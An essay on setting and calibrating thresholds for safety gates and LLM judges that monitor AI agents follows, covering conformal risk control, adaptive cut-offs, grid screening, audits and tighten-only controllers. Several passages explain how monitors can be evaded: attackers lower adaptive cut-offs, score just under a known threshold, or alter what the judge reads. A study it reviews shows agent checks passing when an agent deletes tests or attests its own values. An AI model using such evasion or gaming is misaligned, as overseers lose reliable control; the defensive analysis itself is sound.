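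A harder test placed the true rates of harm close to a limit of 15%, made some groups rare and, in some cases, removed half the outcomes. Only four of the 18 settings reached the required reliability within 20,000 observations. A group that makes up 2% of users supplies 400 of 20,000 outcomes. With that many outcomes, two groups and an overall error allowance of 5%, the monitor's formula gives bounds 14 percentage points either side of the observed rate, so an observed harm rate of 5% would not show whether the group's true rate was below the limit.

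## How a fixed threshold is set and what its error rate means

Engineers can derive a vehicle's cut-off from its brakes and the error bound of its sensor. No such formula exists for a judge that scores emails, so they must set its cut-off from calibration data, which are past cases with known outcomes. Premise 3 is that the error rate they estimate from those cases holds in operation. A change in conditions can make this premise false, but the rate is easy to misread even when conditions stay the same.

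### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a judge gives higher scores to more suspicious actions, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above the cut-off. Ray simulates such a judge with two normal distributions of scores, one for harmless actions and one for violations, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless actions score 0 on average and violations score 2.5. These distributions determine the error rates at each cut-off.

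| Cut-off | False approvals (share of violations) | False blocks (share of harmless actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 20% | 5% |
| 1.22 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.86 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |
| −0.59 | 0.1% | 72% |

Cutting false approvals from 20% to 10% raises false blocks by 6 percentage points. Cutting false approvals from 1% to 0.1% raises false blocks by 29 points, because the cut-off is then moving through the scores where most harmless actions lie.

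Developers cannot work out a judge's false-block and false-approval rates from a single figure for how well it ranks cases. In Ray's study of 23 judges, three rank an attacker's goal above an ordinary task about 81% of the time, but their error curves differ visibly in shape where false blocks are few. Developers therefore need to know the false-block rate at the false-approval rate they intend to accept.

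### The best rule for given information

A cut-off on the judge's score is not always the best use of that score. Take an invented judge whose scores fall into four bands:

| Score | Share of private emails | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 15% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |

A cut-off of 0.5 stops 75% of the private emails and blocks 40% of the harmless ones. If the gate instead blocks the top band and the band from 0.25 to 0.5, it stops 80% of the private emails and blocks only 20% of the harmless ones. This could happen if, for example, the judge gives public staff directories scores above 0.5 because they contain many names and phone numbers.

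The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a score is among private emails than among harmless ones. In the top band, the gate blocks 1% of all harmless emails for every 6% of all private emails it stops, while in the bottom band it blocks 10% of harmless emails to stop 1% of private ones. To stop a given share of private emails while blocking as few harmless ones as possible, the gate blocks the bands in order from the highest ratio to the lowest, and blocks a random part of the last band if necessary. To stop 90%, it blocks the two bands with ratios of 6 and 2 and two-thirds of the band with a ratio of 0.5, which blocks 40% of the harmless emails. Any other rule that stops 90% has to replace some of these blocks with blocks in a band with a lower ratio, and so blocks more harmless emails.

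Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules that use the same information and keep false approvals within a given limit, a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the fewest false blocks. A cut-off on the judge's score does equally well only if the ratio rises with the score. As Ray points out, an ensemble or a wrapper around the judge can beat the likelihood-ratio rule only if it brings in new information. The distinguishability limit, *α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1, is a looser consequence of the same result.

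New information can make a judge much more accurate. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair and their accompanying text were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can only guess which one lacks authorisation, so it would be right 50% of the time. When Ray also showed three models the source of the instruction, the smallest still scored 50%, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 56%, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 97%. Adding the source improved the best possible rule by the same amount in all three cases, but only the largest model made good use of it.

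### Setting the cut-off from known violations

Engineers rarely know the two distributions, so they need a method that works without them. Ray uses conformal risk control, which makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. It has four steps:

1. Collect past violations and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose a target for the false-approval rate, such as 5%.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the known violations that score below it. These are the false approvals.
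4. Choose the highest cut-off for which (false approvals + 1) / (known violations + 1) is no greater than the target.

Suppose a company has 39 past emails that contained private data, and the three lowest scores among them are 0.08, 0.21 and 0.26. A cut-off of 0.21 lets one of the 39 through, which gives (1 + 1) / (39 + 1) = 5%. A cut-off of 0.26 lets two through and gives 3/40 = 7.5%, which is too high. The company therefore sets the cut-off at 0.21.

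The added 1s account for the next violation, whose score is still unknown. If it comes from the same source as the 39 known emails, it is equally likely to hold any place when all 40 are ranked by score. It gets past the gate only if it scores below 0.21, which would make it the lowest or second lowest of the 40, and the chance of that is 2 in 40. The argument needs only this equal likelihood, which statisticians call exchangeability. It therefore holds whether the judge is accurate or useless, although a useless judge gets a cut-off that blocks nearly everything.

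If none of the known violations gets through, the formula gives 1 / (known violations + 1), which is the lowest possible target. With 18 known violations, that is 1/19, or 5.3%, so a 5% target needs at least 19 known violations.

| Target | Known violations needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

With fewer violations than this, the method's only allowed setting is to block everything, which is valid but, as Ray rightly says, vacuous. Harmless cases do not count towards the minimum. The company could use ten thousand ordinary emails to measure how many false blocks a cut-off causes, but not to lower the target. This is a problem for the systems that most need a low target, because a well-run system produces few violations to learn from.

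### What the 5% covers

The guaranteed error rate is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as possible new cases. If many companies each collected 19 violations from the same source and set their cut-offs at the lowest score, an average of 5% of new violations would get through, but the rate would differ between companies. A company's true rate exceeds 5% if none of its 19 examples came from the lowest-scoring 5% of violations, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. By the same reasoning, 14% of the companies would have a true rate above 10%. All of them would have followed the method correctly, but none could tell from its 19 examples whether its own rate was above 5%.

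A company that wants to be 95% sure that its own gate misses no more than 5% of violations needs 59 known violations instead of 19, and must set the cut-off at or below their lowest score. Fifty-nine is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 5%.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. If one violation in 20 is a passing mention of someone's illness, a judge could miss every one of these and still meet a 5% target by catching everything else. A clinic whose emails are full of such mentions would have a far higher miss rate than the company that supplied the examples. The clinic therefore can't use the 5% figure to estimate its own miss rate or the risk in any particular email.

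A 5% rate, like the 31% for the vehicle's gate, is a share of the unsafe cases, not of all decisions. It does not mean that 5% of approved emails contain private data.

An error rate also applies only to the kind of violation it was measured on. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so its cut-off is already built in. On Ray's set of 60 tool calls, it missed 15% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless calls. On the attackers' goals from a public benchmark, it missed 46%, about three times the first rate, with almost the same rate of false blocks.

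### Twenty-three judges at a 5% target

That benchmark is AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack agents that use tools. Ray's 23 judges scored its 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, for a total of 132 instructions. To test the calibration method, Ray split the instructions into two balanced halves, set the cut-off on one half, measured the errors on the other, and then swapped the halves. Ray repeated this for 500 different splits.

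At a 5% target, the method told every judge to block everything. The cause is the number of examples. Half of 35 is 17 or 18 violations, below the minimum of 19, and Ray gives the same explanation. A perfect judge would have got the same result, so it says nothing about whether these models are good enough for the task. The 60 tool calls provide a check on this, because one of the judges there ranked them almost perfectly:

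| Judge (Qwen2.5 model) | Violation ranked above harmless call | False blocks at 5% target | False blocks at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 92% | 100% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 98% | 100% | 3% |
| 32 billion | 99.8% | 100% | 4% |

The method had too few violations to work with at 5%, so the best judge was as useless as the worst. At 10% there were enough for the judges' quality to affect the results.

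On AgentDojo, with a 10% target, Google's open model Gemma-2-9B let through 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks (uncertainty range 66% to 90%). The shortage of examples also contributed to this result. With 18 violations, a single false approval gives (1 + 1)/(18 + 1) = 10.5%, which is over the target, so the cut-off had to be the lowest score of any violation in the half of the data used to set it. One more violation would have permitted one false approval.

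The remaining false rejections come from the limited information the judge had. It saw only the instructions, with no record of who gave them, and some of the attackers' goals don't show where they came from. The gate has to block everything that looks at least as suspicious as the most innocent-looking attack, which includes most ordinary tasks. Ties probably explain why false approvals were as low as 1% when the method allows up to 10%. The judge gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and if several violations share the lowest score, a cut-off at that score blocks them all.

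Ray also asked whether the test could confirm that the targets had been met. The 23 judges and four targets gave 92 combinations. In 24, the cut-off blocked everything. In 26, the upper limit of the uncertainty range for false approvals was within the target. In the other 42, the measured rate met the target but the upper limit did not. For example, Gemma-2-9B at a 20% target had a measured rate of 13.8% and an upper limit of 26.4%. Thirty-five violations are too few both to set most of these cut-offs and to show that they work.

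### Cut-offs that move during operation

One objection to fixed settings is that they cannot respond to later events. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a monitor with a fixed margin does not account for unpredictable situations or noisy inputs. They propose that a running system estimate the probability that its designers' assumptions still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle whose safety proof assumes that its obstacle detector is accurate to within a set distance. The vehicle can only estimate the probability that this assumption holds, and it does so using the same sensors, so engineers would have to calibrate that estimate as well.

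Three methods published in 2026 adjust the cut-off using feedback on individual cases. In all three, approval means accepting a language model's answer or releasing it to a user.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) introduced Selective Strong Verification, which combines a judge that uses few resources with a more reliable check that uses more. The system accepts answers that score above an upper cut-off and rejects those that score below a lower one. It sends everything in between to the more reliable check, along with a small random sample of the high-scoring and low-scoring answers, because it could not otherwise detect its mistakes on those.

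The upper cut-off changes only when the expensive check finds a wrong answer. If that answer scored high enough to be accepted, the cut-off rises by (1 − *α*) steps, where *α* is the target error rate. Otherwise it falls by *α* steps. With a 5% target, one rise of 0.95 steps balances 19 falls of 0.05, so the cut-off settles where 1 in 20 wrong answers scores above it. An answer that had a one in ten chance of being checked counts ten times, to account for the nine like it that weren't checked. The lower cut-off works the same way for correct answers that the system rejects.

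Kiyani and colleagues prove that the false-approval rate stays near the target for any sequence of questions, even one that an opponent chooses. The proof includes an allowance that shrinks as wrong answers accumulate:

(1 + 2*η*/*q*) / *ηN* + √(2 log(4/*p*) / *Nq*) + log(4/*p*) / 3*Nq*.

Here *N* is the number of wrong answers so far, *q* is the lowest probability of a random check, *η* is the step size, and *p* is the probability that the guarantee fails. With *q* = 0.1, *η* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.05, the allowance is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and falls to 3 points after about 100,000. The method did much better in tests on mathematics problems, where a 5% target produced false-approval rates between 4.7% and 5.3%. The theorem would still be of little use to an operator who needs a proven rate early on.

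On small Sudoku puzzles, Selective Strong Verification solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks per puzzle. Running the strong check on every move solved 44.2% with 5.3 checks per puzzle, and the weak judge alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the weak judge was less decisive, and the method avoided fewer strong checks. To provide feedback, a program compared each Sudoku move with the solution, and GPT-4o compared each mathematics answer with the correct one. The researchers already had the correct answers in both tests. An operator would need a person or an outside test to provide the feedback, and the system would have to wait for the result.

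Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend this method to several cheap judges with different prices, each with its own pair of cut-offs. The system picks one judge at random for each answer, increasingly favouring those that have agreed with the expensive check at low cost. It still needs feedback on every uncertain answer and on a random sample of the others, which came to 15% to 25% of all answers in the main tests.

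With a target of 20%, their method kept false approvals between 14% and 20% on four sets of questions. Selective Strong Verification with a single judge exceeded the target on all four, and on the mathematics problems its false approval rate was 77% with one judge and 58% with the other. These failures do not contradict the theorem, because the mathematics test had at most 2,000 answers, and after 300 wrong ones the allowance is still about 70 percentage points with the settings above. The comparison does not show that choosing among judges caused the improvement, because the new method also scores each answer by how many of the model's other attempts agree with it. This agreement score may have mattered more, since the judges gave even wrong mathematics answers an average score of about 0.83.

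Hajihashemi and Shen call the expensive check an oracle and treat its verdicts as ground truth. For the logic puzzles and algebra, the oracle was a program with access to the correct answers. For the other two sets, it was GPT-4o, so there the method learned to match another model's judgments.

An error rate measured against an imperfect check can understate the true error rate. Suppose a system approves 5% of the violations that an expensive check detects, but the check misses 10% of all violations. The system could approve all of the missed violations and 5% of the other 90%. Its true false-approval rate would then be 10% + 4.5% = 14.5%, while its records would show 5%. The same applies to a fixed threshold if a model labeled the calibration data.

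Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, openly accept this limitation and state their guarantee in terms of the verifier. Their example is a hospital with its own medical question-answering model. Under its contract, no more than 5% of the answers it releases may fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and citations. The contract covers this hospital at every moment, so an average over many hospitals is no use. The 5% limit applies to the share of released answers that fail, whereas Ray's limit applies to the share of failures that get released.

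The method tests 15 candidate cut-offs by betting that each one is safe. Every bet starts with a stake of 1. In a simplified version with a 5% limit on failures, each answer a cut-off would release multiplies its stake by 1.026 if the answer passes the check and by 0.5 if it fails. If 5% of the answers fail, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.95 × 1.026 + 0.05 × 0.5 is about 1. If more fail, the cut-off is unsafe and its stake shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe cut-off has at most a 1 in 300 chance of ever reaching a stake of 300. The system certifies a cut-off once its stake reaches 300 and then uses the most permissive one it has certified. With 15 candidates, the chance of ever certifying an unsafe one is at most 15/300, or 5%.

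The hospital releases nothing until the first certificate. In this version, reaching it takes 220 passes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 27 to that number. The full method adjusts the size of its bets to past results. Its guarantee also assumes that answers with worse scores fail more often and that any drift in the failure rate is limited. The guarantee includes an added allowance that shrinks as more answers are released.

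The standard version needs the verifier's verdict on every answer, including those the system withholds, to estimate what would happen under a more permissive cut-off. The method makes sense only if the verdict arrives too late to stop the answer, because otherwise the hospital could withhold every answer that failed. An answer that passes the check can still be wrong, for example if it recommends a permitted dose of the wrong drug.

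In tests on eight sets of questions, with limits between 5% and 25%, the share of failures among released answers never exceeded the limit, and the system released between 29% and 72% of its answers. A fixed cut-off from conformal risk control also stayed within the limits but released nothing on six of the eight sets. Unlike with Ray's judges, a shortage of known failures cannot fully explain this, because the fixed method had roughly 80 known failures on one set of medical exam questions and still released nothing.

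| Method | Feedback it needs | Source of the feedback in tests | Rate it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conformal cut-off | Known violations, before operation only | Benchmark labels | Share of violations approved, on average over calibration sets and cases |
| Selective Strong Verification | All uncertain answers and a random sample of the rest | Known answers, checked by GPT-4o or a program | Share of wrong answers accepted without a check, over the run so far |
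| Hajihashemi and Shen's method | The same | GPT-4o's own judgment, or a program with the answers | The same, across all judges |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Every answer, released or not | A fixed rule-based verifier | Share of released answers that fail the verifier, at every moment |

### Truth beforehand or truth during operation

The main argument for a fixed cut-off is that it has to be checked against the true state only once, before operation. In many systems, nobody can determine the true state after that, or it becomes known only weeks later. An adaptive cut-off would then have little to adjust to except another model's estimates.

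Feedback can also be too slow, even if someone is willing to check. Suppose one approved email in 1,000 contains private data and a person reads a random 5% of approved emails. On average, they will find one violation in every 20,000 approvals, and the cut-off would barely move in that time.

A fixed cut-off is also harder to manipulate. Under Selective Strong Verification, every wrong answer that scores too low for acceptance lowers the upper cut-off slightly. An attacker could therefore send 19 crude violations for each subtle one, lowering the cut-off until the subtle one gets through. The false-approval rate would remain exactly 5%, so the theorem's guarantee would still hold. A subtle violation might also get past a fixed cut-off, but sending crude ones would not improve its chances.

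The best argument for an adaptive cut-off under stable conditions is that it can correct an unlucky start. Of the companies with 19 known violations, 38% begin with a gate that misses more than 5% of violations, and a fixed cut-off leaves them with it. Feedback from operation would gradually bring their miss rate towards the target. It would also reveal a change in conditions, which a fixed cut-off cannot detect by itself.

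The adaptive methods are the better choice when engineers can check cheaply and within seconds whether a decision was a violation, for example by running a test on a piece of code. If checking is slow or expensive, they can keep the cut-off fixed in operation and still check a random sample of decisions. At each scheduled review, they would add the violations they found to the calibration data and set a new cut-off. Using only the violations that the gate blocked would make the judge look better than it is, because those all scored above the old cut-off.

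## What happens to a fixed threshold when conditions change

The vehicle's 15 m rule assumes that its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. On a wet road they might slow it by only half that, and the vehicle would need 20 + 5 = 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. Even with an accurate sensor and unchanged code, the gate would still let it continue at 16 m. Premise 3, that an error rate estimated from past cases holds in operation, fails here because the environment has changed.

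The controller can cause the same failure even when the weather stays the same. If engineers install a new planner that saves time by cutting across gravel, the vehicle meets poor grip far more often than it did when they collected their data. People can also adapt to the threshold. If someone who wants to leak private data learns that the email judge blocks every score of 0.21 or more, they can send the data in a message that scores 0.20.

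These causes need different fixes. If the environment changes slowly, engineers can keep up by updating the threshold with fresh data. A new planner makes the old data misleading from the day it is introduced, but the engineers know when that is. An adversary adapts to each new threshold, so past attempts are a poor guide to future ones.

When violations become more common, a fixed cut-off can keep the same false-approval rate (the share of violations it approves) while violations make up more of what it approves. Suppose a cut-off approves 10% of violations and 90% of harmless actions. If violations rise from 5% to 60% of all actions, they rise from 0.6% to 14% of approved actions. The false-approval rate is still 10%, so a limit on it, such as the one from conformal calibration, holds as long as the violations themselves look the same, but a limit on the share of approved actions that are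 violations may not.

### A cheap score on a stressed power grid

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires that if any single line fails, the remaining lines can carry the power without overloading. To test a proposed setting of the generators, a computer can simulate each possible failure with a full power-flow calculation. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, reports that one such calculation takes about 12 milliseconds on a test grid with 300 buses (the points where lines meet). The grid has about 268 credible failures, so a full sweep takes roughly three seconds. That is too slow to repeat for every setting a controller might try, so operators rank the failures with a score that is quick to compute and run the full calculation only on the highest-ranked ones.

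The score uses precomputed factors that estimate how much of a failed line's flow would move to each of the other lines. Suppose line A carries 100 MW, line B carries 60 MW, and the factors estimate that 30% of A's flow would move to B if A failed. The estimated flow on B is then 90 MW. If B's limit is 100 MW, the gate would skip the full calculation for a failure of A. But the factors are a linear approximation, and if the true flow on B would be 105 MW, the skip is a false approval.

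Manoharan scaled up demand on three public test grids and set a limit of 15% on the share of skipped failures that would overload a line. A fixed certificate uses the highest cut-off that met this limit on past data. It stayed within the limit on the 300-bus grid. On the 118-bus grid and the 1,354-bus PEGASE grid, scores that had indicated "probably safe" no longer did so under heavy load, and between 50% and 86% of the skipped failures would have overloaded a line.

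An adaptive certificate, which moves the cut-off in response to outcomes, did better but still could not get below about 50% on PEGASE. In PEGASE's stressed conditions, 97% of the failures that would overload a line were scored as causing no overload. These failures were mixed with safe ones at the bottom of the scale, so lowering the cut-off could not separate them. If half of the lowest-scoring failures are dangerous, any cut-off that skips some failures will skip too many dangerous ones.

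Other common screens also failed on PEGASE:

| Screen | Skipped failures that would overload a line | Full calculations, as a share of a complete sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the score predicts to be safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Calculate the highest-scoring failures, up to the audit's total | 6.8% | 47% |
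| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The first screen was almost useless. It sent 1% of the failures for full calculation, and 34% of all failures in the test would have overloaded a line, so the skipped ones were about as dangerous as a random selection. A screen that skips everything has the same violation rate as the whole set, so the 67.1% must come from more heavily loaded cases and is not directly comparable with the first two figures. Calculating the highest-scoring failures worked here, but without the audit an operator would not have known to calculate 47% of them.

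### Auditing by full calculation

Manoharan's repair uses the score only to save work and relies on full calculations for safety. For each proposed setting, it has four steps:

1. Compute the cheap score for every possible failure.
2. Pick some failures at random, regardless of their scores, and run the full calculation on each.
3. Start at the lowest candidate cut-off and raise it step by step. At each step, use the sampled failures below the cut-off to compute an upper limit, at 90% confidence, on the share that would overload a line. Stop before this limit exceeds 15%.
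4. Run the full calculation on every failure above the final cut-off, and skip the rest.

For a 15% limit, 15 sampled failures below a cut-off are enough if none are overloads, because 0.85¹⁵ is about 9%, below the permitted 10%. A 5% limit requires 45. In the experiments, the method also chose among eight sample sizes to minimise total work, and allowing for that choice raises the minimum for a 15% limit from 15 to 27. If the lowest candidate cut-off has too few sampled failures below it, the procedure stops at once and skips nothing.

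The guarantee still holds when conditions change because the sample is drawn from the same failures the gate will be applied to. It holds with 90% probability over the random draw, regardless of how the controller behaves or how bad the score is. If the score is useless, the method just calculates everything. The 15% limit covers all failures below the cut-off, including the sampled ones. If the sample includes a fifth of them, the limit for those that nobody calculated is 15% / 0.8, or about 19%.

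The cost depends on the grid and on how strict the limit is:

| Test grid | All failures that would overload a line | Calculations at a 15% limit | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 63% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 buses | 4% | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| PEGASE, 1,354 buses | 34% | 47% | 53% | 76% |

On the 300-bus grid, the time for a sweep fell from about 3 seconds to 0.8. On the 118-bus grid there was little to save, since most failures were dangerous. Manoharan also gives 23% for PEGASE at the 15% limit, but the headline saving of 29% to 75% fits only the 47% figure. At the 15% limit, no more than 1.2% of the unchecked failures on any grid would have overloaded a line. In another test with larger batches of failures, that share exceeded 15% in 5.8% of the batches on the 118-bus grid and in none on the other two. The guarantee permits this in up to 10% of batches.

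Those tests changed the load. To isolate the controller's effect, Manoharan compared two ways of running the 300-bus grid under the same demand. The old operator shared generation out proportionally, while the new controller minimised its cost without accounting for the effects of a line failure. The new controller was a conventional optimiser, and Manoharan leaves testing a learned one to future work. Under the new controller, the share of dangerous failures rose from 30% to 61%. The certificate calibrated on the old operator then let 16.6% through, slightly over its limit, while requiring 54% of the full calculations. The audit let 4.3% through but required 84% of the calculations.

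The breach was much smaller than under heavier load, probably because the proxy score also rose sharply, from an average of 3.75 to 8.71, and so still served as a warning. The experiment shows that a controller can invalidate a certificate, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is large.

Even a valid audit does not establish N-1 security, which permits no dangerous failures. Manoharan recommends the audit only where operators may work to a risk budget. The audit also relies on the full calculation being correct. In a control room, that calculation starts from estimated voltages and flows, so any meter errors that leave the residual unchanged would carry over into it. The method depends on a trusted check that takes milliseconds. An email gate has no such check, so someone would have to read dozens of messages before each new cut-off.

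### Someone who knows the cut-off

Ray gives a bound on the harm an adversary can do to a calibrated gate. Suppose engineers calibrate the gate on ordinary violations so that the risk of any violation getting through in a run of *H* steps is at most *δ*. The adversary may change what the judge reads, within some limit, but the action itself stays the same. Let *η* be the largest rise in the false-approval rate that such a change can cause at any cut-off. The risk over the run is then at most

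*δ* + *Hη*,

which is the target risk plus the number of steps times the worst-case weakening. With a target of 5%, ten steps and a weakening of 2 percentage points, the bound is 25%.

Engineers can restore the original target by calibrating each step to *δ*/*H* − *η* instead of *δ*/*H*. In this example *δ*/*H* is 0.5%, so this works only if the weakening, *η*, is below 0.5 percentage points. If it is 0.2 points, each step must be calibrated to 0.3%. The company then needs at least 333 known violations instead of 199, and Ray's simulated judge would block 60% of harmless actions instead of 53%.

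Ray measured a far larger weakening, of 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. At 20 points, the bound is already 25% for a single action, and from five steps onward it exceeds 100%, which makes it uninformative. The scores of the altered violations moved into the range of harmless actions, so a gate would have to block nearly every action to catch them all.

Ray tested one change to the input at one cut-off on 35 violations, so the result is only a lower limit on the worst case. The repair requires an upper limit, which testing more changes can't establish because an adversary may find a change that nobody tested. The three judges without a clear rise may also still be vulnerable to a different change.

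An alternative is to compute the threshold from data that do not exist until the other party has committed to an action. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this on a verifier that checks the reported output of a language model on someone else's computer. The verifier runs the same step five times, measures the distance in meaning between the reported output and each result, and accepts the report if the median distance is within the threshold.

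Alimoğlu used calibration data to set the published threshold at a constant 0.608. It had to be loose enough for the most variable questions, although honest runs of the same question typically differed by only 0.088. The per-run threshold is the average distance among the five new runs plus one standard deviation. If those runs differ by 0.09 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.13. A report at a distance of 0.25 would then fail, though it would pass under the constant threshold.

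| Reports | Published constant | Best constant, chosen in hindsight | Per-run threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrongly rejected | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| False, not designed to evade a rule, caught | 2 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False, designed to pass the per-run rule, caught | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Running the step more often did not help the constant, because extra runs measure the distance more precisely without changing it.

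Most of the improvement came from a tighter threshold, and some from its unpredictability. In 8 of the 11 evasive cases that the per-run rule caught, the report would have been rejected even if the adversary had known the exact threshold in advance. An adversary who submits only when the chances look good evades the rule more often, and the rule then caught 6 of 10. With three new runs instead of five, it wrongly rejected 3 of the 15 honest reports. Alimoğlu applied the rule to stored results and has not deployed it. Both rules accepted a report that reversed the order of two battles, because the distance measures whether two texts are about the same thing, and these two were.

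In the grid audit and in this verifier, engineers fix a procedure in advance and use it to calculate the threshold from new data. ASTM F3269 similarly allows an aircraft's limit to be a formula.

### Stale checks and hollow checks

When conditions change, a fixed check can become stale or hollow. A stale check blocks good work, as a 500-dollar daily spending cap would after a supplier raised its prices. People complain, and someone investigates. A hollow check still runs and records passes, but it no longer constrains anything. The grid screen had become nearly hollow when it flagged only 1% of failures even though a third were dangerous.

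*Bounded Loops*, by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), studies automated checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. It identifies two defects that let such a check pass almost anything, and explains why defective checks persist. When a check wrongly accepts something, the system reports success, the record looks correct, and nobody has a reason to complain.

The first defect is called vacuity, which means that a check passes when the thing it is supposed to test is absent. For example, a rule that no test may fail passes if the agent deletes all the tests. One real check was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that wasn't on the list. A review of 57 agent loops from a published catalogue found 47 vacuous checks, all in code that had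 already passed review.

The other defect is self-attestation, where the agent supplies the value that the check tests, as when the credit agent itself records its customers' consent. Requiring that something exist fixes vacuity but not self-attestation, because the agent has already supplied the value.

After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately broken results, and the checks accepted none. They then tested the unchanged checks on a new family of defects, and the false-acceptance rate was 23.3%. The earlier zero came from a test set that had already guided the repairs. A company that reruns the same known violations every month can overestimate its checks in the same way, so it needs to add new kinds of violations.

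Complaints can't replace such tests. Suppose an email gate handles 10,000 messages a day, ten of them private, and it misses 5% of the private messages and blocks 20% of the harmless ones. Staff see about 2,000 wrongly blocked messages a day, while one private message gets out every two days, perhaps unnoticed. A company that adjusts the cut-off only in response to complaints will keep loosening it.

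### Allowing only tightening during operation

One safeguard is to prevent the running system from loosening its thresholds. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a controller that may keep its current thresholds, tighten any of them, or stop the agent. This restriction guards against attackers, who could otherwise supply feedback that loosens a threshold, as with the adaptive cut-off that a stream of crude violations would lower.

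The controller tightens when it forecasts that an index combining measures of drift, bias and instability will reach zero too soon. The index runs from −1 to 1, and the controller makes its forecast by fitting a straight line to the last 50 values. For example, an index of 0.4 that falls by 0.01 with each action would reach zero in 40 actions.

One objection is that a system which can only tighten its limits will end up doing nothing. False alarms alone could cause this. If one false alarm a week lowers a cap by 5%, a 500-dollar cap falls to about 35 dollars within a year. Marín and Chaudhary themselves describe a similar loop, in which sparse data on some group lead to strict thresholds, which cause more blocks. The system records these blocks as anomalies, which then justify the strict thresholds.

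Their framework partly addresses this problem. Each threshold has a floor, the tightest setting the designers consider sustainable, and stopping the agent is a last resort. They prove that the controller always has a permitted move, but stopping counts as one, so the proof also holds for an agent that has shut down. They only hypothesize the stronger claim that the agent can stay within its limits without stopping. That claim requires tightening to work faster than conditions drift, and they have not yet tested it.

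The objection therefore applies to a system that keeps tightening its thresholds forever. It is much weaker if people can loosen the thresholds between versions, through a process the agent cannot influence.

The forecast has a separate weakness because the index is a weighted average, so wide margins on some limits can hide a violation of another. With weights of 0.5 for drift, 0.3 for bias and 0.2 for instability, and margins of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8, the index is 0.5 even though the agent has already broken the bias limit. Marín and Chaudhary therefore check each limit separately, but the forecast can still come too late.

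### Gates that a good score cannot offset

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) calls a rule non-compensatory if a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed mandatory condition. An action goes ahead only if every mandatory gate passes, and a gate with an unknown result counts as failed.

The alternative adds up weighted warnings and blocks the action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii took an example from a vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. No single warning can reach 0.6, so a coding agent could write a password into a file if nothing else was wrong. This rule let through 56 of the 63 constructed cases that called for a block and all 24 that called for human review.

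Mandatory gates let none of these 87 cases through. That result overstates how well they work, because they missed 7 of the 24 review cases on the first run, and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and retested them on the same cases. The gates also blocked 2 of 87 harmless changes.

A weighted sum can do just as well with a different threshold. If each warning is either present or absent, the two rules agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Any single warning is then enough to block. At a threshold of 0.26, an action with only the 0.25 warning goes through. (The proof assumes that each warning sometimes occurs alone.)

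A small revision to the rule, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30, lets the system ignore a condition that was mandatory. The system can also ignore a fourth warning added with a weight of 0.10, even if the threshold stays the same. If each condition has its own gate, a reviewer can see when someone has removed one.

Neither mandatory gates nor a weighted sum can stop a violation that no detector notices. A model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates, and 79 of them were violations. Mandatory gates and the best weighted sum let the same 35 violations through. After Zabolotnii excluded the violations that the detectors were never meant to catch and corrected for two faults in the test setup, 16 of 62 still got through.

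### Versioned rules and replay

People who loosen a threshold need to know which decisions will change. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate that stores each decision with its evidence, its reasons and a fingerprint of the rules in force. An auditor can replay an old request under the old rules and get the same decision. Before new rules take effect, developers can run them on stored cases and list the actions that they would newly allow, send to review or deny. They can also use shadow mode, in which the gate applies the new rules to live requests but does not enforce the decisions.

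Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later alteration breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the whole store could still rewrite all of it, so the operator has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else.

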